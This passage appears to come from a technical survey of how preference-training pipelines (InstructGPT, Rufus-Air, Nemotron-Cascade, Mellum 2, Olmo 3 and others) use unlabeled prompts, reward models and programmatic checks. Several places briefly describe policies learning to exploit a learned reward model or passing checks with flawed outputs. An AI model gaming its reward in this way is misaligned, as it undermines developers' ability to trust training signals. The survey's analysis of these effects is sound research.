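Hiding the labels of an existing preference dataset gives a cleaner test, because the responses stay fixed. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used 500 labeled pairs to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The probe then labeled up to 50,000 other pairs for DPO. Policies trained this way consistently beat policies trained directly on the same 500 labels.

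Both methods used the same human judgments, and neither sampled new responses from the policy. The gain therefore came from the additional prompts and their recorded responses, although the larger dataset also allowed more training. The labels didn't need to be very accurate. On HH-RLHF, the probe was right only 57–62% of the time, while human annotators agree with each other about 63% of the time.

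Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used a small explicit reward model, with as few as 125 million parameters, to label pairs for a larger policy. Each pair's weight in the DPO loss depends on the gap between its two scores:

weight = 2 · ( σ(gap) − ½ )

A gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, while a gap of 0.2 gives 0.10. With human labels for 20% of the data, this method beat standard DPO trained on all the human labels.

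In a separate test, Afzali and colleagues kept only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident. Training on these pairs produced a better policy than training on all the model's labels or on the human labels, so the reliability of the labels mattered more than the number of prompts. The results come from single runs, and the responses were judged by another reward model, which may share some of the labeler's biases.

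| Method | Human or original labels | Unlabeled data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 2,000 | 58,000 prompts | Beat a DPO model trained on 30 times as many labels |
| Lee and colleagues, Mistral | 611 | 20,786 prompts with one answer each | Beat all baselines with 10 times as many labels |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | 500 | Up to 50,000 pairs | Beat direct training with 50–100 times as many labels in two of three settings |
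| Afzali and colleagues | 20% of the dataset | The remaining pairs | Beat DPO with 5 times as many labels |

These savings mostly apply to settings where labels are scarce. UltraFeedback's original labels come from GPT-4, so its results don't directly measure savings in human labor. Together, though, the experiments support the view that direct methods can also benefit from unlabeled prompts.

The number of labels a method needs also depends on whose preferences it has to learn. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In one pretrained model, preferred and rejected responses had clearly different average activations, but the difference shrank or disappeared after standard preference training. A developer who scores responses with an already aligned model may therefore lose information about less common preferences before labeling any new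 prompts.

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, considers a small set of human-labeled prompts and a larger pool labeled by a cheaper model. If the cheaper model's errors lean in one direction, treating its labels as human labels biases the DPO loss, and a larger pool doesn't remove that bias.

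## How published training pipelines use unlabeled prompts

Technical reports on released models show which prompts the developer used, but seldom how different prompts would have changed the result, because each release changes the base model, the data and the algorithm together. A good final model therefore doesn't show that its unlabeled prompts helped. Some reports also mention failed runs, which can be more informative because readers can compare at least two options.

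### InstructGPT's two prompt sets

Training the policy on unlabeled prompts goes back at least to InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used separate prompt sets for the two stages. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, of which labelers wrote 6,623 and OpenAI API customers wrote 26,584. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The PPO stage used 31,144 prompts, all from customers and none with human labels.

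Ouyang and colleagues do not report how much the two sets overlap. Even if the PPO set included every customer prompt in the reward model's set, 4,560 of the PPO prompts (15%) were new to the reward model. The policy stage was therefore somewhere between RMB-PO and RMB-PO+. Both sets came from the same stream of customer requests and had a similar mix of uses, so there was little prompt shift. No run restricted PPO to the labeled prompts, so the effect of the new prompts is unknown.

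### Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage pipeline that Amazon built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model with 106 billion parameters. The first stage fine-tunes the model on example answers. The next six use reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use. The last stage trains the policy against an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to make its final answers concise, helpful and harmless.

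The prompts for this last stage came from HH-RLHF. After the team removed records with missing, empty or degenerate responses, 75,815 of 112,052 remained. Training used only the prompts, without the human labels or recorded responses. The policy wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. HH-RLHF is a popular public dataset, so Skywork's developers may have trained the reward model on some of these prompts. Chang and colleagues chose this method over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses, but they report no DPO run for comparison.

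They considered two other public sources of prompts: HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons on general, science, coding and multilingual prompts, and votes from Chatbot Arena. Before training, they used the reward model to score each dataset's recorded responses. Preferred responses outscored rejected ones by an average of 6.65 for HelpSteer3, 4.98 for the Arena votes and 4.18 for HH-RLHF.

HelpSteer3 looked best by that measure, but when the policy trained on its prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model couldn't reliably score responses to such varied and complex requests. They rejected instruction-following and agentic (tool-use) prompts for the same reason. A wide gap on recorded pairs evidently doesn't guarantee useful scores on the policy's own responses, which were probably closer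 in quality after seven stages of training.

The choice of records mattered within HH-RLHF too. Training on the unfiltered prompts noticeably harmed coding and instruction following. This is a little surprising, since the filter targeted bad responses and training used only the prompts. Perhaps degenerate responses often come from degenerate prompts.

The team measured the stage's effect on Arena-Hard v2, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge and an older GPT-4 as the opponent.

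| Arena-Hard v2 | Before the stage | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.06 | 89.05 | +5.99 |
| Creative writing | 38.56 | 52.97 | +14.41 |

Three other scores, one for instruction following and two for competition math, moved by at most 1.3 points. The gains reflect the whole stage, including its penalty for overlong answers. The team also monitored the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard prompts during training. If they used those scores to pick the final checkpoint, the gains may be slightly too high.

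Chang and colleagues ran this stage last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit, and they wanted to limit how long the policy trained under it. However, moving the stage within the pipeline doesn't change its length. Running it last does keep other stages from starting with a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model, but it also leaves no later stage to repair the damage. They say this order worked but give no evidence that it was the best.

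### Keeping to the reward model's own prompts

NVIDIA made nearly the opposite choices for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a pair of reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The developers trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, including most of HelpSteer3, and then drew the policy's prompts only from that dataset, as in RMB-PO. They chose this over RMB-PO+ because they had found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

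They also removed math and competitive programming prompts, which later stages would cover with more reliable rewards. In an early run that kept the math prompts, accuracy on AIME 2025, a high-school math competition, fell by 2%.

HelpSteer3 prompts worked for NVIDIA but failed for Amazon. NVIDIA's reward model was nine times larger than Amazon's and had trained on the labels for those prompts, and either difference could explain the result. Whether a prompt is usable seems to depend as much on the reward model as on the prompt.

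The algorithm may make unreliable prompts more harmful. Both teams used GRPO. In the version that *Nemotron-Cascade* gives, the weight on response i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's scores ) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two responses to a prompt score 5.0 and 5.1. The formula gives them weights of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 10. If the reward model can't distinguish the responses, the small difference between their scores is mostly noise, but the formula weights it as heavily as a large difference.

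NVIDIA ran this stage before its other reinforcement learning stages because it made responses shorter and less repetitive, which helped the later stages. Scores on Arena-Hard rose by 16 to 20 points. Scores on LiveCodeBench rose by 9 to 11 points even though the developers had removed code prompts from this stage, so the policy applied some of what it learned to subjects outside the prompt pool. IFEval scores fell by 14 to 21 points, which the developers attribute partly to a reward model that favored qualities people like over strict compliance with instructions. A later stage with programmatic checks more than made up the loss.

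NVIDIA's later models draw the labeled prompts and the policy prompts from similar sources. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model trained on HelpSteer3, Arena votes and synthetic safety data, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists the same three sources for the policy's prompts.

### Selecting prompts for reliable scores

Apple used reward models both to choose prompts and to score responses. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), human graders disagreed on 20–30% of a sample of preference data, usually on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. The developers trained a second reward model to estimate how consistent the human labels for a prompt would be with its predicted ratings. From each group of similar prompts, they kept those with the highest estimated consistency.

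The new prompt set raised results by 4% on Arena-Hard and 7% on AlpacaEval compared with Apple's previous text prompts, and raised human satisfaction by 1.3–2.0%. The two sets may differ in size and subject, so the selection rule may not account for the whole gain. A rule like this also removes questions on which people reasonably want different answers.

For general improvement, *GLM-4.5* (2025) used only about 5,000 prompts, balanced across 139 narrow categories, or about 36 in each. The rewards combined scores from a reward model trained on human preferences with scores from AI judges. *GLM-4.5* also used a separate set of unlabeled prompts likely to trigger faults such as mixed languages or endless repetition. These faults often appear in fewer than 1% of outputs, so training on ordinary prompts to fix them would waste most of the computing time.

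Rufus-Air and GLM-4.5-Air (the developer's own release) started from the same base model. In Amazon's tests, Rufus-Air scored higher on Arena-Hard's hard prompts (89.1 to 55.0) and lower on creative writing (53.0 to 60.3). Its preference stage had a pool 15 times larger, but the pipelines differ in so many other ways that neither result is strong evidence about the effect of pool size.

### Rewards from programs

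JetBrains, which makes programming tools, avoided learned rewards for Mellum 2, a 12-billion-parameter model. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, say they chose only prompts whose answers a program could check, so that noise from a reward model couldn't dominate training. They ran reinforcement learning twice, once for a model that answers directly and once for one that reasons first, with about 260,000 prompts each time. The prompts cover code, math, tool use, instruction following, puzzles and multiple-choice questions. The programs run test suites, compare answers with known solutions or check the format of the output. (The system also includes a language-model judge for free-form answers, so some rewards may be less clear-cut.)

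Prompts with checkable answers, such as math problems, need no preference labels, and their reward doesn't depend on generalization from earlier prompts. A checker that has the right answer is as reliable on a new math problem as on an old one. The reward-model term drops out of the error bounds, leaving the errors from sampling prompts and responses.

Checking responses automatically requires a test suite or answer key for each prompt, which is another kind of label. A request for career advice, for example, has neither. For some puzzles, a program can generate both the question and the check, so the supply of these prompts is practically unlimited.

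With right-or-wrong rewards, developers usually filter prompts by difficulty. GRPO compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so a prompt has no effect if all its responses get the same reward. With 16 responses per prompt, this happens 85% of the time for a prompt that the policy solves 99% of the time. Kojic and colleagues sampled about 1.5 times as many prompts as they needed and discarded those with identical rewards. For Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues removed problems that the policy never solved or solved more than 80% of the time.

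Programmatic checks also miss flaws they weren't written to detect. In an early run, Mellum 2's direct-answer model began thinking aloud in its math answers, with an average of 7.3 words or phrases like "wait" and "hmm" per response. A penalty cut this to 0.6. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives the example of a badly written summary that gets full marks for staying under 300 words. So for NVIDIA's dedicated reasoning models, the instruction-following reward is zero if a response breaks a rule, and otherwise 1 plus a number between 0 and 1 from the reward model. The learned score is therefore used only to rank responses that break no rules.

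### DPO without a reward model

Ai2 still used DPO for *Olmo 3* (2025), between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The preference pairs needed neither human labels nor a scoring model. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response to each prompt and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. This method can produce a pair for any unlabeled prompt. But the preference depends only on which model wrote each response, so the policy learns what separates a strong model's responses from a weak one's, which may not be what users want.

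For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.1 to 78.6 and lowered IFEval from 83.9 to 80.6. Training with the checked rewards then raised IFEval to 89.0 and lowered AlpacaEval 2 to 74.2. A longer run raised IFEval to 93.8 and lowered AlpacaEval 2 to 69.1, its score before DPO.

When the Instella developers first used DPO to train their own model on Ai2's pairs, the model became less accurate. The same recipe had not reduced accuracy in a model with a simpler architecture. After the developers turned off two mechanisms that spread work across the parts of the network, DPO improved the quality of the model's responses, which suggests that the data had not caused the drop.

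| Model | Source of reward or label | Prompts | Main filtering rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | Open reward model | 75,815 | Remove records with missing or degenerate responses |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Reward model trained on 82,000 pairs | Subset of the same data | Remove math and competitive programming |
| GLM-4.5 | Reward model and AI judges | About 5,000 | Balance 139 categories |
| Mellum 2 | Programmatic checks | About 260,000 per run | Keep prompts with checkable answers |
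| Olmo 3 | DPO on strong–weak pairs, then checks | Largely public collections | Remove overlaps with test questions |

### How much of the pool training uses

The policy may train on fewer prompts than the pool contains. Multiplying the number of training steps by the number of prompts per step gives a rough count of the prompts drawn.

| Run | Prompts in the pool | Prompts drawn | Average uses per prompt |
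|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 31,144 | 256,000 | 8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | At most 82,000 | 102,000 | At least 1.2 |
| Rufus-Air, last stage | 75,815 | 22,000 | 0.3 |
| Mellum 2, direct answers | 260,500 | 128,000 | 0.5 |
| Mellum 2, reasoning | 259,000 | 26,000 | 0.1 |

The Rufus-Air figure assumes one batch of 768 prompts for each of the 29 iterations before the released checkpoint. The Mellum 2 figures exclude prompts the developers sampled but discarded. Even with those included, neither run would have completed one pass through its pool.

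OpenAI reused each prompt about eight times in 2022. The Amazon and JetBrains runs ended with about half or more of their prompts unused, so a larger pool could have changed which prompts the policy trained on in those runs, but not how many.
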